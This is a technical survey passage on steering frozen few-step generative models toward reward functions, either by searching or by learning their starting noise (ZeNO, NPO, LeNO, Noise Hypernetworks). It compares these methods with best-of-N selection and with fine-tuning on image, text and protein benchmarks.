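Unlike ReNO and ORIGEN, ZeNO doesn't need a differentiable reward or enough memory to backpropagate through the generator. Its derivation uses path-integral control, a branch of control theory for systems in which the steering and the random noise act in the same way. Here the system is the starting noise z, which moves randomly between rounds of the search while a control u pushes it. Time is measured in these rounds, not in denoising steps. As in Adjoint Matching, the objective is the final reward minus λ/2 times the squared size of u,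 accumulated over the search.

For such systems, the best push has a formula that involves only unsteered paths. Apart from a factor for the length of the time step, it is

u* = E[exp(r/λ)·ε] / E[exp(r/λ)]

where ε is the first random kick and r is the reward at the end of the path. In words, let the noise drift without steering, see which first kicks led to high rewards, and push in their weighted average direction.

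With few samples, the exponential can give one lucky path nearly all the weight. Kim and colleagues replace it with a straight-line approximation around the mean reward r̄:

exp(r/λ) ≈ exp(r̄/λ)·(1 + (r − r̄)/λ)

The random kicks average to zero, so the constant part drops out and leaves

u* ≈ (1/λ)·E[(r − r̄)·ε]

Kim and colleagues bound the error of this step, assuming the rewards vary little. The leading error in each weight is half the square of (r − r̄)/λ. A reward 0.1λ above the mean gets a relative weight of 1.1 instead of the exact 1.105, but a reward λ above the mean gets 2 instead of 2.72.

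Take a single noise entry, four perturbations and an average reward of 0.5:

| Perturbation | Reward | Reward minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| −1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.48 |

The products average 0.24, so the update increases this entry. The perturbation with the lowest reward contributes most, because a low reward in one direction is evidence for moving in the opposite one.

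The exponential formula at λ = 1 gives a direction of only 0.11 for the same data. Nearly all the difference arises because the four perturbations happen to average −0.125 instead of zero, and the exponential formula includes that average in the direction. Without it, the result would be 0.23. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the straight-line version clearly beat exponential weights, and its lead grew with the number of perturbations. The average of random perturbations tends to get closer to zero as more are added, so this effect can't fully explain that lead.

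*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* links ZeNO's update to evolution strategies, an older family of gradient-free optimisers. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of the average reward over small perturbations of z. Averaging gives even a yes-or-no reward a slope, provided that some perturbations succeed and others fail. If all fail, every reward equals the mean and the estimated direction is zero.

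The estimate is also very rough in high dimensions. When z has 16,384 entries and the search uses 16 perturbations, the estimate can only be a linear combination of those 16 vectors. If the reward is linear in z, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(16/16,384), or 0.03. Each update therefore makes little progress, so the search needs many updates.

### The complete update

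ZeNO makes its perturbations with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which shrinks the current noise slightly and mixes in fresh noise:

z′ = √(1 − β)·z + √β·ε

Neighbor GRPO makes its neighbours the same way, which keeps them standard Gaussian. ZeNO uses β = 0.01, so the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.3 in the earlier Neighbor GRPO example.

In theory, the program should follow each perturbed path to the end of the search before scoring it. ZeNO scores it after one step, which takes less computation and prevents later perturbations from obscuring the effect of the first. Kim and colleagues justify this by proving that a perturbation's influence after H steps fades in proportion to (1 − β)^((H−1)/2). This is a weaker reason, because at β = 0.01 the influence falls by only about 4% over ten steps.

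One round of ZeNO has four stages:

1. The program makes 16 perturbed versions of the current noise, generates an image from each and scores the images.
2. It computes the direction u from the perturbations and their centred rewards.
3. It updates the noise to √(1 − β)·z + √β·ε + η·u, with new noise ε and a step size η of 1.5.
4. It rescales the result to length √d.

For small β, the third stage is close to ORIGEN's Langevin update, with u in place of the true gradient. Kim and colleagues show that the two match when β = 2λη, so without the rescaling, many small steps with an accurate u would sample from the tilted noise distribution. With the settings above, β = 2λη implies a λ of about 0.003, at which a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply an image's odds by 20. Kim and colleagues also report the best reward among all the noises the search visited. In the image experiments, ZeNO therefore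 works as a reward maximiser, although its theory describes a sampler.

Such a small λ also makes the straight-line approximation less accurate, because the rewards of neighbouring images probably differ by many times λ. The direction is still a valid estimate of the blurred reward's gradient, which the Langevin update requires.

The push can gradually change the length of the noise, and the rescaling corrects this. In one dimension, rescaling would ruin the method by forcing every z to 1 or −1. It matters little when the noise has thousands of entries, because almost all Gaussian vectors with that many entries already have nearly the same length. Like ReNO's penalty, rescaling does not prevent patterns within the noise.

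### A test with a known answer

Kim and colleagues first tested ZeNO on a two-dimensional distribution with three clusters, each with its own reward, where they could compute the correct tilted distribution.

| Method | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.139 | 0.673 | 0.188 | 0 |
| ZeNO | 0.140 | 0.700 | 0.160 | 0.003 |
| Gradient updates | 0.412 | 0.384 | 0.204 | 0.248 |

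ZeNO came close to the target, while gradient updates of the same size gave a lower average reward than no guidance. The reward is nearly flat in places, so the local gradient can lead to the nearest cluster instead of the best one. Perturbations can reveal a better cluster across the boundary. But 16 perturbations cover every direction well in two dimensions, which they can't do in the high-dimensional noise of an image model.

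### Image results

The image tests used four one-step generators: the distilled models DMD2 and SDXL-Turbo, the consistency model LCM, and DF-GAN. DF-GAN is a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator that also starts from noise. ZeNO ran for 200 rounds with 16 perturbations each, or 3,200 generator calls per image. The other searches used the same number of calls, and the two gradient-based ones, ORIGEN and Ψ-Sampler, also backpropagated. The table shows the mean PickScore, which every method optimised directly.

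| Generator | One image | Best-of-N | ORIGEN | Ψ-Sampler | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | 20.49 | 22.29 | 21.83 | 22.56 | 22.68 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 21.65 | 23.08 | 21.50 | 23.35 | 23.43 |
| LCM | 18.53 | 20.65 | 18.83 | 21.11 | 21.53 |
| DF-GAN | 19.48 | 21.33 | 20.98 | 20.81 | 21.34 |

ZeNO scored highest on every generator, although its lead over best-of-N on DF-GAN was negligible. On the two distilled models, the lead was 0.35 to 0.39. By comparison, training on PickScore with Flow-GRPO raised a different model's score by 1.59.

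ORIGEN's results are suspiciously low. Its PickScore on SDXL-Turbo and its aesthetic score on LCM are both below those of a single ordinary image. The published algorithm keeps the best image it has visited, including the first, so on average it should not end below its starting point. Kim and colleagues may have scored its last image instead of its best, or tuned it badly. The comparison with Ψ-Sampler, adapted here to search the noise of a one-step generator, is more informative. ZeNO matched or slightly beat it on the distilled models without using gradients.

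GenEval provides no gradient, so Kim and colleagues could compare ZeNO only with best-of-N. They tested counting and position, where ordinary generation often fails and search has room to improve the results.

| Generator | Skill | One image | Best-of-N | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | Counting | 0.163 | 0.838 | 0.950 |
| DMD2 | Position | 0.090 | 0.840 | 0.760 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Counting | 0.513 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
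| SDXL-Turbo | Position | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.680 |

GenEval has 80 counting prompts and 100 position prompts. ZeNO's lead in counting is therefore nine prompts on DMD2 and three on SDXL-Turbo. Best-of-N leads in position by eight prompts on DMD2 and 22 on SDXL-Turbo.

Kim and colleagues blame ZeNO's losses on its dependence on the first noise vector, and its small steps support this explanation. Without any push, the noise after 200 rounds would still have a correlation of 0.37 with the first vector. If the first noise puts the dog on the wrong side of the chair, small changes may never move it across, whereas best-of-N tries 3,200 unrelated layouts. Starting ZeNO from the best of a few hundred random draws might combine the strengths of both methods. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) also names limited exploration as a weakness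 of simple noise search, along with unstable updates.

All the search scores in this table also call for caution because the same detector guided the search and graded the result. If the detector wrongly accepted one incorrect image in a thousand, it would have a 96% chance of accepting at least one of 3,200 incorrect images, and best-of-N would count the prompt as solved. A score of 0.95 after 3,200 attempts is also not directly comparable to the 0.95 that Flow-GRPO reached with one image per prompt.

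Kim and colleagues tested for loss of variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. The score fell slightly in the first rounds and then stayed level. This is evidence against a collapse in variety, but it does not show whether images with a higher PickScore were also better by other measures.

### Compute and step size

On DMD2, PickScore rose steadily with more perturbations per round and with more rounds. In a comparison by running time, best-of-N levelled off while ZeNO kept improving. Both methods can generate many images in parallel, but ZeNO has to finish each round before it can start the next, so extra GPUs speed it up less than they do best-of-N.

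The search is slow compared with the generator. Shin and colleagues timed a best-of-32 run on SD-Turbo. At that speed, 3,200 candidates would take about four minutes, several times as long as ReNO takes.

ZeNO is also sensitive to β. On SDXL-Turbo, the aesthetic score was 6.00 at β = 0.01 but about 4.59 at 0.05, and it was no better at 0.10 or 0.30. Each round adds more than twice as much fresh noise at β = 0.05 as at 0.01, which can undo progress from earlier rounds. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* also searches without gradients, but only within trust regions, which are neighbourhoods around promising noises.

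### Protein backbones

Protein design is a clearer example of why gradient-free search is useful. The program ProteinMPNN proposes several amino-acid sequences for a backbone, and another program, ESMFold, predicts how each would fold. The reward is higher the closer the best predicted fold is to the original backbone, and the backbone counts as designable if the root-mean-square deviation between the two is below 2 ångströms. Gradient methods can't use this reward because the sequence-sampling step isn't differentiable.

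The generator was Riemannian MeanFlow (RMF), which makes a backbone in one step. Its starting noise gives every amino acid a random position and a random orientation. ZeNO's usual update works for positions but not for orientations, because adding two rotation matrices does not give a rotation. Kim and colleagues therefore rotate each orientation by a small random angle, which keeps the distribution of orientations uniform.

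For the larger of two RMF models, ZeNO raised the share of designable backbones from 0.14 to 0.32. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.90, using perturbations that did not preserve the distribution of the starting noise. In that version, one-step generation without search also scored higher, at 0.35, so other parts of the test must have changed too. The newer result is safer to use. By that measure, ZeNO still more than doubles the yield without retraining, which could suit a laboratory that needs only a few backbones.

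Taking more sampling steps may be a better use of computation than search. In the earlier version, RMF reached 0.82 with five network evaluations and no search, while ZeNO generates, redesigns and refolds a batch of backbones in every round.

### The range of a frozen generator

Every noise search returns G(z) for some z, so it can't produce an output outside the generator's range. For example, the DF-GAN in these tests draws birds, so no starting noise will make it draw four clocks.

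The network accepts any vector as starting noise, but an extreme one may lead to an image that ordinary noise would almost never produce. Such images tend to look unrealistic, so ReNO and ZeNO control the length of the noise vector.

Ma and colleagues see this limit as protection. When they picked images by aesthetic score, the CLIP score fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, and the model could have made each selected image anyway. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of reward for too long, image quality collapsed.

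A failed search does not prove that the model can't produce an output. DMD2 placed objects correctly in 9% of single images, yet best-of-N found an image that the detector accepted for 84 of the 100 position prompts. If a correct image turned up once in a thousand draws, 3,200 draws would fail to produce one only 4% of the time. For most of the other 16 prompts, correct images must be rarer than that or impossible, and the search results don't distinguish between these two cases.

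## NPO and LeNO, which train a model to choose the starting noise

ZeNO generates hundreds or thousands of images to improve one, and the next output needs a new search. Amortised search avoids this repetition by freezing the generator and training a second model once to turn ordinary Gaussian noise into noise likely to produce a high-scoring output. Each output then takes one pass through the noise model and one through the generator. If the noise model reproduced the tilted noise distribution exactly, the outputs would follow the reward-tilted distribution.

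An early example, *Golden Noise for Diffusion Models* (2024), trains a network to adjust the starting noise slightly based on the prompt. The network learns from a dataset of good noises collected beforehand and filtered with HPSv2. It can only imitate this dataset, so later methods score the images generated from the noise model's own outputs.

### Noise Hypernetworks and an approximate penalty

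Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained such a model with the reward's gradient. The same group had developed ReNO, and the new method learns to do in one step what ReNO does in up to 50. A network f computes a correction, and the generator receives z + f(z). Training minimises

E[½‖f(z)‖² − r(G(z + f(z)))]

which corresponds to λ = 1. The gradient passes from the reward through the frozen generator to f. The network f is the generator itself with added LoRA weights, so it already responds to prompts. Its output starts at zero, which means that training begins with the base model's own images.

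The squared length of the correction stands in for the KL divergence between the corrected noise and ordinary noise. The exact divergence is

KL = E[½‖f(z)‖² + tr(J) − log|det(I + J)|]

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Eyring and colleagues drop the last two terms because they become small when f changes slowly with z. For a constant shift they are exactly zero, but they can be as large as the term that remains. Suppose f shrinks every entry of the noise by 10%. The exact divergence is 0.0104 per entry, while the penalty is only 0.005. A smaller shrinkage gives nearly the same ratio, since both parts fall with its square. The penalty therefore undercharges corrections that squeeze the noise together, which can reduce variety.

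In a first experiment, the reward was the redness of the image. Direct fine-tuning soon produced images that no longer looked natural, and at the normal learning rate the generator collapsed to pure red within a few updates. The noise model made images redder with little loss in ImageReward.

The main experiment ran on six H100 GPUs with ReNO's four rewards and about 70,000 prompts. GenEval was not among the rewards. The table shows the results for SANA-Sprint with one generator step.

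| Method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.67 | – |
| Noise hypernetwork | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Best-of-N | 0.79 | 15 |
| ReNO | 0.81 | 30 |

The noise hypernetwork achieved almost half of ReNO's gain in a hundredth of the time. Although it was trained with the generator taking one step, it also helped at four steps, where it raised GenEval from 0.73 to 0.77 while direct fine-tuning lowered it to 0.62. The fine-tuning baseline only backpropagated the reward, as DRaFT does, so the result is weak evidence about methods that also keep the generator close to its teacher.

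### NPO trains a flow over noise vectors

NPO (Noise Policy Optimization), which Shin and colleagues published in October 2026, needs only the reward's value. Its noise model is a small flow model that starts from Gaussian noise z₁ and follows its own velocity field for ten steps to a vector z₀, which the generator uses as its starting noise. For SANA-Sprint, the noise model has 14 million parameters, compared with the generator's 600 million.

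DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching can't train a one-step generator directly because they need a velocity at every noise level. NPO's noise model does predict such a velocity. The "finished sample" in this case is the vector z₀, and its reward is r(G(z₀)), so the generator is just part of the black box. One round of training on images works as follows:

1. The noise model produces eight starting noises for each of eight prompts. The generator turns them into images, and the reward function scores them.
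2. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each score to get the advantage A.
3. It mixes each z₀ with fresh noise ε at three random levels, zₜ = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε, and adjusts the weights to reduce

A·ρ·w(t)·‖v(zₜ, t) − (ε − z₀)‖² + λ_ref·‖v(zₜ, t) − v_ref(zₜ, t)‖²

Here ρ estimates how much more probable z₀ has become since the program drew it, and w(t) weights the noise levels. The first term uses an ELBO likelihood, as Advantage Weighted Matching does. It makes starting noises that led to good images more probable and the others less probable.

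The second term keeps the noise model near a reference flow that leaves the noise unchanged:

v_ref(z, t) = (2t − 1)/((1 − t)² + t²)·z

This flow shrinks each vector to 71% of its length by t = 0.5 and then stretches it back to its original length. Training starts from this flow, so the first images match the base model's.

The second term only approximates the KL penalty because it weights every noise level equally. Using the weights that would make the likelihood estimate a true lower bound barely raised the reward, much as Choi and colleagues had found for larger models. NPO therefore targets the tilted distribution but is not guaranteed to reach it.

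### Direct fine-tuning, search and learned noise on the same images

Shin and colleagues compared all three approaches on prompts that each name an animal, and ran every method themselves. The table shows the results for one-step SD-Turbo with the aesthetic predictor as the reward.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Generator runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.09 | 1 | 0.06 |
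| Best-of-32 | 6.57 | 32 | 2.51 |
| ReNO | 6.52 | 13 | 2.42 |
| ZeNO | 6.50 | 482 | 30.78 |
| NPO | 6.46 | 1 | 0.15 |

NPO achieved about three quarters of best-of-32's gain in a seventeenth of the time. It still takes 2.6 times as long as the base model, because the noise model runs for ten steps. Distilling the noise model into a single step could remove most of this overhead.

Direct fine-tuning didn't improve the aesthetic score. With Flow-GRPO, SD-Turbo stayed at 6.11 and SANA-Sprint went from 6.28 to 6.27, while NPO raised SANA-Sprint to 6.55. Shin and colleagues had to add Gaussian noise to the finished image to give a one-step generator a usable probability. Flow-GRPO could then learn only from how this noise changed the score, which is probably a very weak signal. FAV-B, a version of FAV for black-box rewards, didn't raise the aesthetic score either. On JPEG compressibility, it cut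 SANA-Sprint's file sizes by 40%, compared with 8% for Flow-GRPO and 72% for NPO.

To isolate the effect of training the noise, Shin and colleagues also trained NPO's noise model with Flow-GRPO's loss and a noisy sampling path. This raised SANA-Sprint's aesthetic score to 6.48. Most of the improvement therefore came from applying reinforcement learning to the starting noise instead of the generator, and NPO's loss added the remaining 0.07.

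When the generator takes four steps, Flow-GRPO can use the intermediate states and does raise the reward. The table shows SANA-Sprint's results. The compressibility reward is the negative of the file size, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward in training | Method | Reward | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | Base model | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Aesthetic score | Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
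| Aesthetic score | NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Compressibility | Base model | −0.515 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Compressibility | Flow-GRPO | −0.111 | −2.00 | 0.11 |
| Compressibility | NPO | −0.185 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Flow-GRPO reached the higher reward on both tasks but over-optimised. On compressibility, its images lost nearly all their variety and connection to the prompt. NPO also had the better trade-off on the aesthetic task when the researchers varied the strength of the penalties, so the difference isn't only due to how far each method pushed the reward. But NPO over-optimised compressibility too, losing two thirds of its ImageReward and half its diversity. A frozen generator can still make dull images that compress well, and a noise model can learn which starting noises lead to them.

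The baselines for direct fine-tuning were also fairly weak. SANA-Sprint also lost variety when fine-tuned with Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT, but Shin and colleagues applied both methods as if its output were an instantaneous velocity. Lin and colleagues had already found that few-step generators do better when the method recovers the true velocity. The comparison also leaves out TDM-R1 and reward-weighted transport, which keep the generator close to a teacher or to its original images. The results are strong evidence against using Flow-GRPO unchanged on few-step generators, but not against fine-tuning these generators in general.

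### Text and proteins

The text experiment used ELF, the four-step generator whose sampling times Shin and colleagues had fixed to make it deterministic. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text was about a given topic. For science, the base model's average reward was 0.13. Flow-GRPO raised this to 0.59, but the entropy of the words within a text fell from 5.11 to 0.33, and some of its final samples were a full stop repeated 1,024 times. NPO reached 0.94 and kept the entropy at 5.14, with slightly higher perplexity than the base model. From one starting noise, the base model wrote about an American football player, but with the trained noise model it wrote about scientists and energy. The entropy measures variety only within each text, so it would not show whether the noise model kept leading to similar texts.

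Best-of-64 did about as well as NPO, with a mean of 0.96, but took 5.87 seconds per text instead of 0.07.

For proteins, the generator made backbones of 150 amino acids in five steps. The reward favoured a mixture of helices, sheets and coils, with extra weight on sheets because protein generators tend to make too few of them. Designability was not part of the reward, so it served as a check on quality. The similarity column gives the average structural similarity between pairs of backbones, so lower values mean more variety.

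| Method | Reward | Share designable | Similarity | Seconds per backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.86 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.28 | – |
| FAV-B | −0.70 | 0.13 | 0.33 | – |
| Best-of-256 | −0.29 | – | – | 17.71 |
| ZeNO | −0.73 | – | – | 22.72 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Flow-GRPO's higher reward was worthless because none of its backbones was designable. NPO far exceeded best-of-256, which can only find structures that turn up about once in a few hundred draws. NPO trains its noise model on the best structures from each round, which makes even rarer ones likely in later rounds.

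NPO's gain also came with drawbacks, as its backbones became much more alike and the share that were designable fell by about a third. That share varied widely between the five training runs (mean 0.30, standard deviation 0.29), and each run's figure came from only 32 backbones, so a laboratory would have to check each trained noise model before using it.

### An independent test of ZeNO

ZeNO scored below best-of-N in all three comparisons, although it took longer and generated more candidates per output. It used 482, while best-of-N used 32 for images, 64 for texts and 256 for proteins. Kim and colleagues had found that ZeNO scored higher than best-of-N in most of their own tests when both methods used 3,200 candidates.

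The length of the search explains part of the difference. A budget of 482 candidates allows about 30 rounds of 16, compared with 200 rounds in the original tests. Without the reward's influence, the noise after 30 rounds would still have a correlation of 0.86 with the first vector, so the search stays close to where it began. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they timed both methods on SDXL-Turbo. Best-of-N started ahead, with a PickScore of 22.81 to ZeNO's 22.50. ZeNO led by 23.15 to 23.08 after 100 seconds and by 23.52 to 23.20 after 300 seconds.

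*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, a later paper by ZeNO's developers, repeated the comparison with 800 candidates. ZeNO's lead in PickScore on SDXL-Turbo was only 0.05, down from 0.35 with 3,200 candidates. A short search can thus remove most of ZeNO's advantage, but it doesn't fully explain why ZeNO lost to best-of-32, which had a fifteenth as many candidates.

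The rewards may have contributed. ZeNO's push in each round is proportional to the differences in reward between neighbouring noises, so a suitable step size depends on the reward's scale. Shin and colleagues used the default step size for every reward. With a topic classifier, most texts and their neighbours probably score near zero, which leaves ZeNO almost no signal. Best-of-64 can still succeed in that case, as long as one of its 64 texts is about science.

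ELF's starting noise is also larger. It has 524,288 entries, 32 times as many as SD-Turbo's, so 16 perturbations give less information about the right direction. But ZeNO also gained little on proteins, where the noise should have only a few hundred entries, so size can't be the only problem.

The implementation may be another cause. ZeNO's code was not public, so Shin and colleagues wrote their own version from the published algorithm. That algorithm returns the last noise vector, whereas Kim and colleagues reported the best one the search had visited. Shin and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and penalty of every trained method, including NPO, but left ZeNO at its default settings. Even so, in both groups' results, best-of-N does better in a short search, and ZeNO needs many rounds to outperform it.

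### LeNO learns from perturbations of one noise vector

In November 2026, the developers of ZeNO turned it into a trained method called LeNO (Learning Noise Optimization). A network μ takes the starting noise and the prompt and predicts a helpful change. LeNO adds some randomness to this change and rescales the result to the length of the original noise:

a = η·μ(z, prompt) + σ·ε

z′ = ‖z‖·(z + a)/‖z + a‖

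In the image experiments, η is 0.3 and σ is 0.2. The change a follows a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute and LeNO can train with GRPO's ratios and clipping. Flow-GRPO had to add noise to the finished image to get such a probability, while LeNO adds it before the generator runs, so the noise doesn't harm the image.

For each starting noise, LeNO draws 32 versions of a, generates an image from each and compares their rewards. All 32 share the same z, so the differences in reward come only from ε. The update moves μ towards the changes that scored above average. At the first update, this is the direction ZeNO would estimate around the same point, apart from scale. ZeNO uses the direction once, while LeNO trains the network to predict it for any starting noise. The best direction depends on the noise vector, and when μ received only the prompt, the reward rose a little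 and then levelled off.

LeNO's penalty has a firmer basis than the one in *Noise Hypernetworks*. If q is the distribution of the corrected noise, then

KL(q ‖ N(0, I)) ≤ (η²/2σ²)·E‖μ(z)‖²

The proof has three steps:

1. If μ is zero, z′ is still ordinary Gaussian noise. Adding ε favours no direction, and the rescaling restores the original length.
2. With the network's μ, the change a is Gaussian with the same spread but a mean of η·μ. The divergence between the two distributions of the pair (z, a) is therefore η²‖μ‖²/2σ², averaged over z.
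3. In both cases, z′ is the same function of z and a. Applying the same function to two distributions can't increase their divergence.

The right-hand side depends only on the length of the network's output, and the proof doesn't require the correction to be small or invertible. Passing the noise through the generator can't increase the divergence, so the bound also holds for the finished images.

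The bound can be very loose, though. If μ shifts every noise vector by the same small vector of length ℓ, the true divergence is about 0.48ℓ², but the bound at σ = 0.2 is 12.5ℓ², or 26 times as large. LeNO sets the penalty's weight by trial and error. With ImageReward as the training reward, the gain was 0.19 without the penalty. A weight of 0.01 steadied training and raised the gain to 0.25, but the full weight of 1 cut it to 0.01.

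### LeNO's image results

The main image test trained a separate LeNO model on SDXL-Turbo for each of three rewards.

| Method | Network runs | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| Noise hypernetwork | 2 | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best-of-800 | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| ZeNO | 800 | 5.75 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
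| Ψ-Sampler | 800 | 5.95 | 23.18 | 1.42 |
| LeNO with best-of-50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

LeNO alone achieved 32% of best-of-800's gain on the aesthetic score, 59% on ImageReward and 74% on PickScore. Drawing 50 corrected noises and keeping the best image (last row) matched or beat every search that used 800 network runs, including Ψ-Sampler, which also needs gradients. A trained noise model can therefore improve a search by supplying better candidates.

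LeNO beat the noise hypernetwork on all three rewards without using gradients. But the hypernetwork ran with default settings that its developers had chosen for a combination of four rewards, which may be why it gained almost nothing on PickScore. When both methods trained SANA-Sprint's noise on that combination, the hypernetwork raised GenEval from 0.67 to 0.71 and LeNO to 0.70.

Checks for over-optimisation during the first 800 updates were encouraging. The variety of images for the same prompt never fell below 97% of the original, and it was between 99% and 106% at the end of that period. Each model also improved slightly on the two rewards it had not trained on. Training ran for as many as 5,000 updates, so these checks may miss damage that appears later.

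### What training costs and when it pays

LeNO's protein experiment, like ZeNO's, used two versions of the one-step generator RMF and rewarded designability. The larger version made designable backbones 29% of the time. ZeNO raised this to 40% with 480 scored candidates per backbone, and LeNO raised it to 42% without scoring any at inference. For the smaller version, the share rose from 15% to 28% with ZeNO and 31% with LeNO. The backbones became only slightly more similar to one another.

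Training LeNO took 1,000 updates with 36 scored backbones each, or 36,000 in total. ZeNO scores 480 backbones for each one it produces, so LeNO requires less scoring overall when more than 75 backbones are needed.

ZeNO takes a lot of computation, however, and the laboratory could instead generate ordinary backbones, check each one and discard those that fail. With the larger generator, one designable backbone takes an average of 3.4 checks without LeNO and 2.4 with it. At about one check saved per designable backbone, the laboratory would need roughly 34,000 of them before LeNO had saved as many checks as its training used. With the smaller generator, it would need about 10,000. Training used four sequences per backbone and the final evaluation used eight, so both numbers might halve if a training check takes half as much work as a final one. Without LeNO, fifty designable backbones from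 the larger generator would take only about 170 checks.

Filtering works well here because nearly a third of the backbones already pass. A trained noise model is more useful when good outputs are rare, as sheet-rich proteins were in NPO's test, or when the reward has no pass mark and a higher score is always better.

LeNO's settings imply that training generates and scores at least 640,000 images for each reward. LeNO with best-of-50 scores higher than best-of-800 and uses 700 fewer network runs per image, so it could make up for the image generation in training after about 900 images. This estimate leaves out the computation for updating the weights, which would raise the number. For someone who would otherwise accept the first image, LeNO doubles the number of network runs, so it is worth using only if the better image justifies the extra computation.

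## One fine-tuned image against the best of N base images

Singhal and colleagues compared search only with weak fine-tuned models. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) sets up a fairer test by measuring how many images the base model must generate before the best of them is as likely to be correct as a single image from a fine-tuned model.

### The experiment

Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, which was trained with GenEval as the reward. Both models take 1.75 seconds to generate an image on an A100 GPU.

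The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording, but none appeared in training. In 258 of them, the objects are ones that GenEval's detector can recognize, combined in harder ways, such as "four cakes and three chairs" or "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 use everyday objects that the detector cannot recognize, such as a crown or a sunflower.

Bhatnagar kept the practical picker separate from the judges, which decide whether an image is correct. In the GenEval tests of ZeNO, one detector did both jobs. The practical picker, a vision-language model called InternVL3.5-8B, checks whether each image shows what the prompt describes and picks the one with the highest probability of "yes". The first of the two automatic judges, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also a vision-language model and answers separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The second applies GenEval's rules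 to the objects that the detector OWLv2 finds. An image counts as correct only if both judges pass it.

Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote down the picker, the budget of 16 images and a single main test. The plan is a time-stamped file in a private repository, which is weaker protection than a public registry. Bhatnagar also helped the base model by choosing its guidance scale on separate prompts to make best-of-16 as accurate as possible.

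Three people who were not authors also labelled images, without knowing which model had made them. Two of them made nearly all the labels in the main human checks. In the first check, these two agreed on 98 of the 100 images they both judged, but most images have only one label.

### The exchange rate

Let A(N) be the share of prompts for which the picker's choice among N base images is correct, and let a be the share for which one fine-tuned image is correct. The exchange rate is

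N* = the smallest N with A(N) ≥ a

Bhatnagar computed A(N) exactly by averaging over every possible set of N stored images. Suppose there are n images for a prompt, ranked by the picker's score. The image at rank j wins if the set includes it and none of the images above it. This has probability

C(n − j, N − 1) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N images from n. With four images and N = 2, the winning probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. If the correct images are at ranks two and four, the picker succeeds a third of the time. A perfect picker would succeed five times out of six, because only one of the six pairs contains no correct image.

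In the main test, the perfect picker uses the judges' verdicts to choose a correct image whenever there is one. Nobody can use such a picker in practice, but it shows how often at least one of the base model's N images is correct.

| Images generated | Picker | Correct by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 base image | – | 41.2% |
| 16 base images | PickScore | 46.5% |
| 16 base images | CLIP score | 47.2% |
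| 16 base images | Vision-language model | 58.8% |
| 16 base images | Perfect | 75.6% |
| 1 fine-tuned image | – | 68.0% |
| 16 fine-tuned images | Vision-language model | 77.8% |

With a perfect picker, the exchange rate is 7.5, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 10.0. If the base model succeeded 41.2% of the time on every prompt, just over two images would match the fine-tuned model. The actual number is higher because many of the base model's successes are on easy prompts, where extra attempts add little, while on other prompts it almost always fails.

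The number of base images that one fine-tuned image is worth depends on the prompts. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compared the same two models on GenEval2, using the benchmark's own metric to pick the best image. One fine-tuned image scored 0.235, compared with 0.180 for one base image and 0.337 for the best of four, so it was worth fewer than four base images. By 32 images each, the base model had moved slightly ahead. In Bhatnagar's test, the fine-tuned model still led by 11.8 points at 32 images each with a perfect picker. The two results can both be right, because GenEval2's prompts have more parts and its metric gives partial credit. On GenEval's own prompts, *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) found that one fine-tuned image was worth 31 base images on average.

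### Best-of-16 with a practical picker

In the main test in Bhatnagar's plan, the best of 16 base images, chosen by the vision-language picker, was 9.3 points less accurate than one fine-tuned image (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling the number of images to 32 raised accuracy only from 58.8% to 60.3%.

The picker causes much of this shortfall. For 75.6% of the prompts, at least one of the 16 images passed both judges, but the picker often chose one that didn't. Larger pickers from the same family narrowed the gap slightly, to 6.2 points with 14 billion parameters and 8.4 with 38 billion. Two pickers from other families left gaps of 11.4 and 13.9 points.

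Picking images with the GenEval reward also worked less well than picking them with the vision-language model. On the prompts whose objects the reward covers, best-of-16 reached 43.2% with the reward and 46.0% with the vision-language model. Yet a model trained on this reward gets 54.6% of the same prompts right with one image. A reward can apparently be more useful for training than for picking. One possible reason is that training averages over many images, so some of the reward's errors cancel out, while picking favours the images that the reward overrates most.

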